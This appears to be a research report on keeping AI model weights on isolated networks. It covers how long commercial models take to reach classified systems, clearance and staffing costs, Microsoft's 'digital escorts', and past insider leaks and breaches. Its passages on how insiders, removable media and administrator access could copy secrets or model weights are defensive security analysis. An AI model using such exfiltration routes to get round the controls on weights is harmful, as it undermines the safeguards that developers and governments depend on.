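Little is public about how these models get updates or what the developers' staff may do on the networks. During the court case, in April, Anthropic said that it had no "kill switch" for Claude in classified settings and that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had a legal interest in saying so, but the claim fits what is known about isolated networks, where a developer can't simply send a command from its own offices. If so, a new version would wait until the customer chose to install it.

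Under that arrangement, a hacker who broke into the developer's ordinary network could not use it to reach the copy of the weights on the classified side. The serious drawback is that the developer can't see how people use that copy or recall it if something goes wrong, and has to trust someone else's guards. Each additional network that receives a model adds another copy of the weights to protect, so the Pentagon's wish for several suppliers on two levels of network creates many more places where a thief could steal one.

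### Where the time goes

The lag has four obvious parts: transferring the file, adapting the software, obtaining the hardware and getting accreditation. The transfer time is negligible in every case. The trip with the briefcases almost certainly took no more than a few days, out of a lag of up to 134 days.

In the first part of the GPT-4 case, engineering and hardware work took up all of the nearly 14 months between the public release and the day the model went live, and Microsoft had started before the release. Microsoft's account doesn't separate the time spent on each. Rebuilding a supercomputer and building a new set of supporting programs would each take many months, and the work could have gone on in parallel. The Los Alamos case suggests that hardware matters a great deal, because the laboratory already had a suitable machine running and had a model in use within four and a half months.

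Once the machine and supporting software exist, accreditation becomes the largest part of the delay. GPT-4 ran at the Top Secret level for 8 to 11 months before officials approved the service for general use. OpenAI released GPT-4o 11 days after GPT-4 went live there, so almost all of GPT-4o's delay fell within that wait. Microsoft may have spent some of that time installing GPT-4o and fixing faults that testers found, rather than on paperwork.

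Later models may be able to skip much of this process. Officials approved Azure OpenAI as a service, and Phillips lists no separate approval for each model. If a new model runs on the same machines behind the same controls, reviewers have less to examine, much as Sandia could approve containers built from approved parts with little review. But Microsoft hasn't published the rule for adding models, and an agency might still insist on testing each one.

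The breakdown should also include negotiation. The Pentagon's unclassified chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, is a useful comparison because it has no air gap to cross. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. A contract dispute kept Claude off the platform. In June, OpenAI expected to launch in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). ChatGPT and Grok appeared on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), almost nine months after officials said they would soon follow. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) mentions months of security testing before the launch.

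Maven's users on classified networks probably had ChatGPT before most military staff could use it for unclassified office work on GenAI.mil. GenAI.mil could serve three million people, far more than Maven, which might justify more testing for GenAI.mil. Even so, if officials want a model badly enough, they can apparently get it onto an air-gapped network faster than they could get it through an ordinary government approval.

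### Is the lag shrinking?

Commercial AI models are probably reaching classified systems faster than before. GPT-4 took 415 days, and o3 took at most 134. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, however, especially since GPT-4 went into a commercial cloud that Microsoft had to adapt, while o3 went onto a laboratory's existing machine. OpenAI's open-weight models took between two and eight months at Livermore, which is consistent with the lag for o3.

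In May 2026, newer AI suppliers said the military had cut the time to bring them onto Secret and Top Secret networks from 18 months or longer to less than three months, according to a Reuters story published by KSL, *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*. The suppliers had reason to flatter a customer, and the figure measures how long it takes to bring in a company, not how old its model is by then. But events that summer make the figure believable. If Maven's users had switched models "months" before 10 September, they did so no more than about three months after the May agreements. Some of the companies had earlier contracts, which would make the true interval longer.

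Part of this improvement should last, because Microsoft won't have to work out again how to run a large language model without the internet. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also told DefenseScoop that Anthropic's early work had made it easier for its rivals to follow. Some of the improvement may have come from the dispute, because the Pentagon had a deadline for replacing Claude and pushed to meet it. Officials can also accredit a system faster by examining less and accepting more risk. The public record doesn't show how much time was saved this way, and AI labs should be more cautious about copying this than the other changes.

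Even a short lag matters when developers release models so often. OpenAI released GPT-4o less than two weeks after GPT-4 went live in the Top Secret cloud. By the time officials had approved GPT-4o there, OpenAI's customers could use o1. When Los Alamos announced that it was running what it called OpenAI's latest reasoning model, OpenAI had been selling GPT-5 for three weeks.

How often an agency updates its model matters as much as how quickly the first one arrives. Suppose each new model takes three months to reach the classified side, and the agency installs one every six months. The model will be three months old just after an update and nine months old just before the next, or six months old on average. With yearly updates and the same three-month lag, the average rises to nine months and the maximum to 15. None of the suppliers publishes an update schedule. When Keating visited Los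 Alamos in January 2026, o3 was nine months old, and Vox mentions no newer model on Venado.

Access to a recent model also doesn't guarantee the tools that make it useful. One official told Vincent in September that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to features GenAI.mil lacked, such as a way for other programs to call the models and a connection to email. GenAI.mil is unclassified, so an air gap wasn't the cause, but both connections would be harder to build behind one.

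A frontier AI lab that isolated its own weights would avoid most of this delay. Its newest model would be trained inside the isolated network, so its researchers would have it before anyone else, and the lab would decide when a system was safe enough to use. The researchers would still have to wait for tools and models from outside, but they could usually do without those for a few weeks. Release would be harder, because the lab would have to move the weights out to the machines that serve its customers.

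## What contracts, job notices and clearance figures show about staffing cost

No operator of a classified cloud or air-gapped supercomputer appears to publish what isolation adds to its costs. Contracts give prices for whole computing services, and the laboratories' budgets combine classified and unclassified work. Clearance figures and job notices are more useful because they show who may work on an isolated system and how long employers wait for them. These sources suggest that much of the extra cost comes from keeping a separate cleared workforce large enough to cover nights, holidays and resignations.

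### What the contracts pay for

In 2013 the CIA awarded AWS a $600 million contract. It covered commercial cloud services for all the intelligence agencies, according to Nextgov's *A decade-old risk led to ‘phenomenal partnership’*. Spread over ten years, that would be $60 million a year. The agencies would have needed computing and storage anyway, so only an unknown part of the money paid for isolation.

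AWS completed the region in less than 18 months. Doug Wolfe, the CIA's chief information officer, said in AIwire's *Spy Agency Adding Capabilities to its AWS Cloud* that the agency provided only concrete pads and electricity. AWS supplied the rest, which Wolfe called a big investment, so the contract price may not reflect what the region cost to build. Wolfe also admitted that agencies were adopting the cloud more slowly than the CIA had hoped. A new region needs most of its operators from the day it opens, even if it has few customers.

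Later contracts are larger but just as hard to interpret. In 2020 the CIA chose AWS, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle to compete for individual orders under a successor to its first cloud contract, worth billions of dollars. The National Security Agency (NSA) separately gave AWS a $10 billion contract, which Nextgov describes as central to moving the agency's data, including intercepted communications, to a commercial cloud. That is almost 17 times the value of the CIA's first contract, probably because the NSA wants more computing, not because isolation has a higher price. AWS also plans to invest up to $50 billion in government AI and supercomputing, but that figure includes unclassified regions.

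The reported contract values don't give the price of the same service in a public region and a classified one, which would be the most useful comparison. There is some indirect evidence that sharing the cost helps. Salesforce, a business software company, used to run its products in its own data centres. For its Top Secret customers, it chose to use AWS's region instead of having a contractor operate a separate copy. A Salesforce executive called this the best decision for the company and its customers, though he was speaking at an AWS conference.

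### The laboratories' computing budget

The Department of Energy's *Laboratory Tables* (2026) lists Livermore's budget for Advanced Simulation and Computing, the programme behind its weapons simulations, as $297.4 million in fiscal 2025 and $238.2 million in 2026, with $233.3 million requested for 2027. The end of El Capitan's construction may explain part of the fall. The figures cover one laboratory and do not separate the cost of isolation from the rest of the programme.

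NNSA received $25.4 billion for 2026 and asked for $32.8 billion for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). Livermore's computing line is less than 1 per cent of either figure. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists a further $115 million, which Congress provided in a 2025 law, for using AI in nuclear security. That money is for NNSA as a whole, not just Livermore.

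Livermore's security budget is the closest published figure for the cost of protection. It was $100.6 million for 2026, about two-fifths of the computing budget line, and the request for 2027 was $103 million. But this money pays to protect the whole laboratory, which would need guards and fences even without a supercomputer.

### How long a clearance takes

An application for a clearance has three stages. In the first, called initiation, the applicant submits a long questionnaire. In the second, investigators check the answers. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Security* says they may take fingerprints, search credit and other records, and interview people about the applicant's character, homes, jobs and education. In the third, called adjudication, an official decides whether to trust the applicant with secrets.

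The Energy Department's Q clearance is roughly equivalent to Top Secret and its L clearance to Secret, according to ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025). The table uses the more common names, Top Secret and Secret.

| Applicants | Period | Top Secret | Secret | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors | 2026 | 243 days | 197 days | All |
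| Energy Department contractors | October to December 2025 | 141 days | 93 days | Fastest 90 per cent |
| Whole government | October to December 2025 | 205 days | 92 days | Fastest 90 per cent |

ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site, reported the defence contractors' figures from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). The Energy Department gave its figures to NISPPAC (2026), a federal committee where agencies and contractors discuss the rules for classified work in industry. The government-wide averages are from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics FY2026-Q2* (2026).

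The first row is the best guide for a cloud company because it covers contractors and includes the slow cases. Leaving out the slowest tenth makes the average much shorter. The government-wide figures also include many military recruits, and ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) gives this as the reason they differ so much from contractors' figures.

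Energy Department contractors still seem to get their decisions sooner. Their Top Secret investigations took about 108 days, slightly longer than the 97 for defence contractors, but adjudication took 29 days instead of 126. For different counting methods alone to explain that gap, the slowest tenth of the Energy Department's cases would have to average about 1,000 days in adjudication. A backlog is a more likely explanation. DCSA had been finishing old investigations quickly, which sent a surge of cases to adjudicators, according to NISPPAC's minutes of the same meeting.

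The wait could grow again, because the number of pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year, according to the Performance Accountability Council. GAO, Congress's auditor, examined clearance statistics from 2024 and found inaccurate or incomplete data, a calculation error at DCSA and unmeasured time in the initiation stage. The figures are good enough to show that employers wait for months, but too unreliable for small differences between them to mean much.

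A clearance may not be enough to start work, because intelligence agencies separately approve access to sensitive compartmented information and many also require a polygraph test. A Pentagon official told NISPPAC, a federal advisory committee on industrial security, that an Air Force pilot programme cut the time to process that approval by 60 to 80 per cent and recovered about $100 million a year in time that contractors could bill. If the savings were proportional to the time cut, the delay had been costing roughly $125 million to $167 million a year. The official's figure is a rare public estimate of what waiting costs, but the official was promoting the programme and the minutes don't explain the calculation.

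Cleared staff also need an approved place to work. Contractors told the committee that accrediting some secure facilities was taking 12 to 18 months, and blamed a backlog at a single accrediting organisation. An employer starting from nothing could therefore wait several months after its staff were cleared before they had anywhere to do classified work.

### Who can get a clearance, and what they earn

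Citizenship rules shrink the pool of recruits. The most sensitive nuclear weapons jobs are open only to US citizens, according to Press Enterprise's *Understaffed nuke agency hit by DOGE and safety worries*. For sensitive but unclassified cloud systems, ProPublica reports that the Pentagon also accepts US nationals and permanent residents. Frontier AI labs recruit researchers from around the world, so they would lose expertise as well as money under a citizenship rule.

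A Pentagon legal official told NISPPAC that 98 per cent of security clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably. The main problem for an employer is therefore the delay, not the risk that a recruit is ineligible.

An employer can avoid most of the delay by hiring people who already have a clearance. Within the Defense Department, officials took an average of one or two days to accept such a person in the first half of 2026. AWS's job notices for its classified regions ask for a current clearance. Hiring cleared people works well for one company but does not increase the supply of them, because AWS takes them from other employers.

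Competition for the same people should push up their pay, but the evidence for how much is weak. The *Security Clearance Guide 2026* (2026), on a recruitment site's blog, puts the premium at $30,000 to $45,000 a year for mid-career staff with a Top Secret clearance and access to compartmented information. It cites a 2024 pay report by ClearanceJobs. Both sites make money from recruiting cleared workers, so they have reason to advertise high pay. Cleared workers may also have different skills and live in more expensive places than the workers they are compared with, so the clearance may not account for the whole difference.

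Job notices show more clearly what an employer pays, but not how much extra it pays for cleared staff. Amazon offered base pay of $105,200 to $188,200, depending largely on location, for a job on the team that standardises routine work in its classified regions. The minimum requirements included an associate's degree or a technical certificate. The pay looks generous for a fairly junior post, but Amazon may pay similar salaries for comparable jobs that don't require a clearance.

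### Which jobs need a cleared person

Amazon expects engineers on this team to do their on-call work from secure facilities, whereas an on-call engineer for an ordinary cloud can often fix a fault from a laptop at home. The company must therefore either keep someone in the building at night or accept a delay while an engineer travels there. Amazon also wants these engineers to do routine procedures in secure facilities during the day, which rules out much remote work.

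Classified data centres need cleared staff for much more than running servers. In its advertisement for a director of classified data centres, Amazon Web Services lists planning, network construction, software tools and physical security as parts of the job, and expects the director to build and retain a cleared team. Large cloud companies already employ people to do all this work, but AWS has to duplicate at least some of these roles for its classified regions because its uncleared specialists cannot enter the buildings or log in to the systems.

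The "Model Parity" engineer at Amazon Web Services brings outside companies' AI models to the government regions and works on both the unclassified and classified sides. Packaging a model could happen on the unclassified side, and only installing and testing it requires access to the classified side. Amazon combines these tasks in one job and requires a current Top Secret clearance with a polygraph for all of it.

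This combination uses an expensive, scarce employee for some work that an uncleared engineer could do. The same engineer looks after software vendors, so a busy month with them could delay new models. AWS also requires staff on both engineering teams to obtain a matching clearance from each government agency they work for, which adds vetting after they are hired.

The job notices are good evidence that AWS wants cleared people for these tasks, but they don't show what the tasks cost. They don't show how many people AWS employs, whether it filled a post, or how much of the work exists only because of isolation, since a public region also needs on-call engineers. A company may also ask for more than it needs, then hire someone who doesn't meet every requirement.

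### Covering every hour and replacing people

Two calculations give a sense of scale. Both are illustrations with assumed working hours and turnover, not figures from an operator.

A post that must be staffed day and night needs five people. A week has 168 hours, and an employee with a 40-hour contract works an average of about 34 hours a week if holidays, illness and training take up 39 working days a year. Dividing 168 by 34 gives 4.9, which rounds up to five. A two-person rule, under which nobody may work alone on a sensitive system, raises the number to ten.

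At the salaries in Amazon's notice, base pay would be $526,000 to $941,000 a year for five people and $1.05 million to $1.88 million for ten. Benefits, managers and the secure building would add to the cost. An operator that kept one person on site at all hours for each of three jobs, such as running the servers, maintaining the network and guarding the building, would need 15 people even without a two-person rule.

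Isolation accounts for only part of this cost, since public clouds run at night too. But a global company can pass night work to staff in a country where it is daytime, and one team can look after many regions. Cleared Americans on an isolated network have to cover their own nights, and they serve only a few regions. The burden is greatest for a small operator, because covering the post takes five people whether they look after a hundred servers or thousands.

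The second calculation estimates how turnover adds to the payroll. Suppose a company employs 100 cleared people, 15 leave each year, and each replacement waits about eight months for a Top Secret clearance, close to the 243-day average. Multiplying 15 recruits a year by two-thirds of a year gives ten people waiting at any time. If the company hires them before they are cleared, it must pay 110 people to have 100 working on the classified side.

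The result depends heavily on how long clearance takes. At the Energy Department's average of 141 days, about six recruits would be waiting. If every recruit already had a transferable clearance, there would rarely be anyone waiting. Recruits could also write or test software on the unclassified side while they wait. AWS has plenty of this work because it divides jobs between uncleared developers and cleared operators, but a company with only an isolated system would have less.

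Staffing would cost less for an AI lab that isolates its own weights. The lab would normally vet its own staff instead of waiting for government clearances, so it might have only one or two recruits waiting at a time. Night cover would cost the same. The lab could reduce that cost by letting automatic systems stop a failing training run until morning, but idle processors are also expensive.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

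For almost a decade, Microsoft used a cheaper way to meet the Pentagon's staffing rules. Engineers in China and other countries helped maintain its military cloud systems, while Americans with security clearances typed the commands. Microsoft called these Americans "digital escorts". ProPublica revealed the arrangement in 2025.

When a foreign engineer took on a support request, an escort met them on a video call. The engineer briefly described the job, such as installing an update or changing a firewall, and sent the commands, which the escort copied into the government system. The contractor Insight Global had a team of about 50 escorts who handled hundreds of these exchanges a month with engineers in China, according to a member of the team.

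Many escorts could not judge what they were typing. Insight Global advertised an escort job starting at $18 an hour, with a Secret clearance as the main requirement and technical skills only as an advantage. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said an escort would have no idea if a script labelled as a repair was harmful. He thought such a script could disrupt only a limited number of systems, and saw the escort as a witness who also provided a recording. An escort still in the job thought the company would eventually notice an attack, but had "no idea" whether that would be before any damage.

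The arrangement covered cloud systems at Impact Levels 4 and 5, which hold sensitive military data below the classified levels. ProPublica did not report its use in Azure Government Secret or Top Secret, and the Defense Information Systems Agency said it used escorts in "select unclassified environments". Microsoft later told ProPublica it had used a similar arrangement in GCC, another of its government clouds. ProPublica did not establish that any supervised engineer had attacked a government system.

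Microsoft replied that its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that its escorts had the right clearances and training. The claim about access is true only in a narrow sense, because someone who dictates commands to a person who doesn't understand them has considerable control over the system. Microsoft also cited automatic code reviews, monitoring and an internal approval process called Lockbox. These could catch some attacks, but Microsoft declined to explain Lockbox in detail.

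Microsoft also said it had told the government about the arrangement. The security plan that ProPublica obtained did not mention foreign engineers or operations in China. Microsoft may have disclosed more in other documents, but a former Pentagon chief information officer said he had not known about the escorts.

Cost was a major reason for the arrangement. Indy Crowley, who negotiated with officials for Microsoft, told ProPublica that the Pentagon had raised the possibility of hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud. He said the extra labour would have made moving to the cloud too expensive for the government. He gave no figures and was defending a system he had helped create, but his account is unusually direct evidence that staffing restrictions affected a provider's decisions.

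At the advertised wage of $18 an hour, a full-time escort earns about $37,000 a year. Fifty escorts would cost about $1.9 million a year, compared with $5.3 million for 50 engineers at the lowest salary in Amazon's notice. The comparison is rough, because Amazon required a higher clearance and Microsoft still had to pay its foreign engineers. But it suggests that employers pay much more for a clearance combined with technical skills than for a clearance alone.

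Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon systems in July 2025. In September, the Defense Department changed its rules, ProPublica reported. Foreign staff must now come from "non-adversarial countries", and the escorts who help them reach a system must be technically qualified in it. Providers must log the identities of the foreign worker and the escort, the worker's country, the commands and any changed settings.

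Requiring escorts to have technical skill addresses the central weakness but removes much of the saving. An escort who understands the system well enough to spot a harmful command could probably make many of the repairs alone, and would expect to be paid for that skill. An AI lab that separated its developers from its operators would face the same trade-off and should expect to pay some operators like developers.

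## What audits and breach reports show about the limits of isolation

Air gaps seem to have worked well against attackers who arrive over the internet. In 2020 and 2025, hackers got into unclassified systems at NNSA, which oversees the weapons laboratories, and press accounts report no damage to classified systems. Air gaps have done much less to stop people who already had permission to use a classified network. In 2008, an unsophisticated worm also got onto a classified network from a flash drive.

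Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because they include only the breaches that someone found and disclosed, and there is no public count of the attacks that isolation stopped.

### People with permission to be inside

Chelsea Manning was an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq with access to the Pentagon's Secret network, including diplomatic cables that had little to do with her job. In 2010 she copied hundreds of thousands of documents to removable media and gave them to WikiLeaks. Her workstation could write to discs, and nobody intervened when she downloaded far more than her work required. A court-martial convicted her in 2013. The Pentagon has since blocked most computers on the Secret network from writing to removable media, and a presidential order in 2011 required agencies with classified networks to set up programmes to detect insider threats.

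Edward Snowden worked for contractors at an NSA site in Hawaii, mostly as a systems administrator. Administrators need broad access to maintain a system, and he used his to copy a large number of Top Secret documents, which he gave to journalists in 2013. No second person had to approve what an administrator copied. After the leak, the NSA introduced a two-person rule for administrators and announced plans to cut their number by about 90 per cent through automation.

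*House Intelligence Committee Review of Edward Snowden Disclosures* concluded that, despite these changes, the NSA and the other intelligence agencies had not done enough to prevent another leak, more than three years after Snowden's began. Barton Gellman, one of the reporters who had received Snowden's documents, called the committee's summary "aggressively dishonest" in a critique for The Century Foundation, an American think tank. Snowden has never stood trial, so no court has tested either side's account of him. The committee's criticism of the agencies is more credible than its portrait of Snowden, because the committee oversaw those agencies and their failures reflected badly on it too.

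Jack Teixeira was a junior airman and IT specialist at an Air National Guard intelligence unit on Cape Cod. He read classified material unrelated to his job and shared it with a small group on Discord, an online chat service. The material then spread beyond the group. A federal court sentenced him to 15 years in prison in 2024.

Teixeira's colleagues had noticed questionable behaviour. His unit did not respond properly to at least four security incidents, according to CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"*. The Air Force inspector general held Teixeira alone responsible for the leaks. But some members of the unit had deliberately kept their concerns to themselves, and the inspector general counted this and the unit's poor security culture among the main contributing factors, Benjamin (2023) reported in *Air Force Inspector General Releases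 Report on Discord Leaks*. Unit members had also failed to inspect their areas properly, Good Morning America reported.

The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, and removed the wing's commander. It also took the intelligence group off its mission. Other Air Force organisations were still carrying out that mission eight months after Teixeira's arrest (MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members in wake of Discord intel leak* (2023)).

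The air gap made little difference in these cases because the government had cleared all three people to work on the classified side. A two-person review like Livermore's for outgoing files would not have stopped them either, since it covers only files that a user submits. It would have been more useful to limit what each person could open and copy, and how long colleagues could ignore a warning.

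Some of these methods are harder to use on model weights than on text. Teixeira shared some of what he read by rewriting it, which works for a paragraph of intelligence or a description of a training method. Someone typing five characters a second without a break would need almost 1,200 years to copy out the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model. An administrator with Snowden's level of access and a way to attach storage could copy those weights in hours.

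### The infected drive of 2008

In 2008 someone in the Middle East used a flash drive to move data from the Pentagon's unclassified network to its classified one, and transferred a worm along with the data. "Up to that point, we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated," William Lynn, the deputy defense secretary, said later, according to CHDS, a homeland security centre at the Naval Postgraduate School.

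Lynn disclosed the incident in 2010 in *Foreign Affairs*. He blamed a foreign intelligence agency for what he called the most significant breach ever of US military computers, according to *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures* (Daniel, 2010). Some insiders doubted that a foreign spy agency was responsible, according to an article republished by Brookings.

Both sides of the dispute described a fairly simple program, so the worm's origin matters less. "It isn't the most capable threat, but that's the point," Lynn said in Route Fifty's *The cyberattack that awakened the Pentagon* (2010). Either spies got into the classified network without needing their best tools, or the network was open to malware that nobody had aimed at it.

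The official US definition of an air gap allows people to carry data across by hand, as happened with the drive. Any isolated network needs new data and software, so its operators have to keep some route open, and anything on the unclassified side can cross by the same route. A strict air gap makes crossings slower and less frequent, but a person carrying a drive can't see what is on it.

Lynn warned that the worm could have sent data to servers under foreign control, but he did not say that it had sent any classified documents. A one-way link like Livermore's would have blocked any such transfer, but it would still have delivered the infected file.

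No theft was proven, but the Pentagon took nearly 14 months to remove the worm. The difficulty helped persuade it to create Cyber Command, which now defends its networks. The Pentagon banned flash drives in November 2008 and later amended the ban, ExecutiveGov reported. Manning copied files to other removable media more than a year after the ban began.

### The disks that never existed

In July 2004 Los Alamos reported that two classified computer disks were missing. According to Route Fifty's *Los Alamos security breach prompts crackdown* (2004), the laboratory's director, Peter Nanos, told staff that "if you can't keep track of classified materials, you can't work here". On 16 July, after a laser had also partially blinded a student, he suspended all but the most critical work.

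The Department of Energy concluded, and the FBI confirmed, that the two disks had never existed and that staff had only recorded bar codes for them (SecurityInfoWatch's *Critical Los Alamos Security Report Released* (2005)). The laboratory said it might have discovered this quickly if two employees had not falsified an inventory sheet to show that the disks were there (SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*).

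The suspension lasted about seven months, but most people were back at their normal work much sooner. For GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), auditors traced how the laboratory sorted 384 activities by risk and restarted them in stages:

| Risk | Activities | Examples | When almost all had resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 341 | Administration, unclassified computing | Mid-August 2004 |
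| Moderate | 25 | Light laboratory work | November 2004 |
| High | 18 | Nuclear materials, classified removable media | February 2005 |

A few critical experiments that had continued throughout needed special oversight until May 2005. The deputy secretary of energy, the department's second-highest official, had to approve any restart of work with classified disks and removable drives.

Los Alamos estimated that the shutdown cost $121 million, while NNSA gave $370 million as an upper limit. GAO accepted neither figure. The laboratory had not recorded how many hours people spent on the shutdown, so it estimated them with a formula that left out most support costs. Including those costs would have raised its estimate to about $155 million. NNSA counted a whole department as idle until its last activity resumed, even if most of its staff had been working for months.

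The shutdown also took up much staff time. Each employee had to meet a supervisor one-on-one and complete reading and training before low-risk work could restart. A 15-member board spent at least four months reviewing restarts. Staff found 430 problems they had to fix before work could resume and another 3,047 to fix afterwards. Not all of the time was lost, because some scientists unable to do their usual experiments wrote papers or caught up on lower-priority work. GAO examined costs and schedules, so its figures leave out any resentment among staff.

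Managers said almost all the affected programmes had caught up by the end of September 2005. The weapons programme kept all but one of its major delivery dates unchanged, partly by leaving scientists less time to analyse tests and correct designs. The government also cut the University of California's fee for running Los Alamos by $5.8 million, according to the news site SpaceWar.

Nanos was also responding to the laser accident and a rising number of safety incidents, so secrecy explains only part of the shutdown's cost. But thousands of people stopped work partly because the laboratory could not quickly prove that two small objects had never existed. An AI lab that kept copies of its weights on portable drives could face the same problem after a mistake in its records.

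### Computers without disks

Los Alamos responded by getting rid of as many portable disks and drives as it could. According to GAO, the laboratory had already cut its classified removable media from more than 80,000 pieces to about 35,000 after earlier losses. During the shutdown it cut the number to 20,000 and put the remaining pieces in 20 central libraries, where security specialists counted them every day. It moved the information onto its classified network and destroyed the old media.

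The next step was to remove storage from people's desks. In May 2004 the energy secretary had proposed removing the disks from classified desktop computers within five years, and the Department of Energy (2004) said in July that it would look at moving faster. In this setup, the processor and disk sit in a locked room and the user has only a connected screen, keyboard and mouse, so staff can work on a classified file without having anywhere to save a copy.

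The conversion was still under way in October 2006, when police on a drug investigation found a USB drive and documents containing classified information at a subcontractor's home. GAO noted that the subcontractor had a security clearance. The department later ordered Los Alamos to fix long-standing weaknesses in how it protected classified information.

By March 2008 the laboratory expected to meet a September deadline for the new computers, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Diskless Conversion Project helping Lab manage information security risk* (2008). The project had no extra funding at first. Before granting an exemption, the laboratory considered whether it could remove the workstation or move the person who used it. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Medialess Computing*, a set of slides from one of its weapons groups, reports that after the conversion all 1,566 classified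 users the group served had diskless desktop computers. Only the computers controlling machinery still had disks.

This change addressed how Manning and the subcontractor took information out, and it did not depend on colleagues noticing suspicious behaviour. It protects less against administrators, because somebody still needs access to the locked room. It also moves everything onto the network, where one badly protected account may expose far more than one lost disk would.

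### Attacks that stopped on the unclassified side

The best public evidence for isolation comes from attacks on organisations that have both isolated and connected networks. In December 2020 suspected Russian hackers got into the Energy Department and NNSA as part of a campaign against several federal agencies. A person familiar with the attack told Fortune (2020) that it affected unclassified systems.

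On 18 July 2025 attackers began using a previously unknown flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, against the Energy Department and NNSA. Ben Dietderich, the department's press secretary, said the department was "minimally impacted" and was restoring the small number of affected systems, according to Cyber Daily. An unnamed person said no sensitive or classified information was known to have been compromised, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025).

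In August hackers also entered NNSA's Kansas City plant through SharePoint flaws that the plant had not patched. The plant makes about 80 per cent of the non-nuclear parts in the US nuclear stockpile (Slashdot's *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws*, quoting the trade publication CSO Online).

An air gap would help here because, even if a classified network ran the same faulty software, someone on the internet could not send it the malicious request. That gives the network's administrators more time to install a patch, which they need because the patch has to cross the gap too.

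Still, these cases are weaker evidence than they first appear. Dietderich credited the limited damage to the department's use of Microsoft's cloud and its security systems, not to isolation. The hackers may not have tried to reach the classified side, or may have found enough of value without it. Other breaches may also have gone undetected, because investigators can find only what a network's monitoring has recorded.

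### What auditors found on classified systems

GAO's *Information Security* (2009) reports poor monitoring on the classified network at Los Alamos, which had more than 3,900 computers and devices and about 3,800 users. Auditors examined five important systems on the network. The laboratory recorded logins but missed other events that could have revealed misuse. It did not label individual documents with their classification or keep an inventory of them, so it could not tell whether someone was reading files they had no right to see.

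The auditors also found that the laboratory managed some passwords insecurely and gave users more access than their jobs required. In their own tests, they found numerous weaknesses that the laboratory's tests had missed. GAO put the details in a separate classified report, so public readers can't judge how easily an attacker could have exploited these weaknesses.

Patching was inconsistent because each division looked after its own computers and the central security office could not force the divisions to follow the laboratory's rules. Outside supervision was also thin. NNSA had only two full-time posts for overseeing security there in February 2009, according to Route Fifty's *Security lacking for Los Alamos classified network, GAO says* (2009). NNSA generally agreed with GAO's findings.

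The 2008 worm and the insiders were already past the air gap, where unpatched software or excessive permissions would help either of them get further. Isolation gives an operator more time to fix faults, but it can also make the fixes seem less urgent and easier to put off.

GAO also reported that Los Alamos spent about $433 million on the network from 2001 to 2008, in 2009 dollars. Annual spending rose from about $20 million to $80 million, or about $21,000 per user by the end. Only $45 million of the total went to the core security programme, which the laboratory considered underfunded in 2007 and 2008. These figures cover running the whole network, so they don't show how much isolation added to the cost, but they come closer than the laboratories' overall computing budgets.

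Los Alamos was not the only Energy Department site with security weaknesses. In 2008 the department's inspector general found weaknesses in how five of the six sites it audited protected systems holding national security information, including security plans that did not address some risks (Nextgov's *Energy IG finds flaws in DOE IT security* (2008)). Managers accepted two of the four recommendations and disputed the rest.

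More recent public audits focus on management. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) checked NNSA against six basic practices for managing risk. For ordinary IT, which includes the computers used to design weapons, NNSA had fully adopted four of the practices and its contractors had fully adopted three. Neither had a complete strategy for continuous monitoring. Three of the seven contractors that run NNSA's sites did not think their contracts required them to check their subcontractors' cybersecurity.

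NNSA agreed with all nine recommendations, and GAO has since closed them, largely based on new directives, plans and strategies. These are real improvements and show that NNSA has told its contractors what to do, but they don't establish that patches now arrive on time.

The Department of Energy inspector general's recent annual reviews cover only unclassified systems. According to MeriTalk, the department had closed 19 of 63 earlier recommendations by the 2024 review. For the following year, the inspector general issued 33 findings, 13 of them repeated from the year before. Unclassified systems also matter to the classified side, because software often passes through them before it gets there.

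Private contractors also run about 5,500 classified systems. DCSA, the agency that oversees classified work at private companies, inspects them, but in 2023 it completed only about a third of the reviews it was supposed to do, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026). DCSA officials said they found 1.5 to 2.5 times as many vulnerabilities for each year that a review was late. DCSA asked for more inspectors in 2023, but by September 2025 the Pentagon office responsible had not adopted any of its proposals, saying DCSA had not supplied enough data to justify them. The Pentagon accepted GAO's four recommendations, which included better tools for analysing risk.

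DCSA's records suggest that procedures fail more often than technology. Of the 1,032 vulnerabilities still open in September 2025, 58 per cent concerned procedures, training or decisions about who could see classified information, and 11 per cent concerned the security of information systems. DCSA also recorded 815 security violations that were open at some point that year, most of them "data spills", in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system. Contractors report most violations themselves, so the total partly depends on whether they notice and report them.

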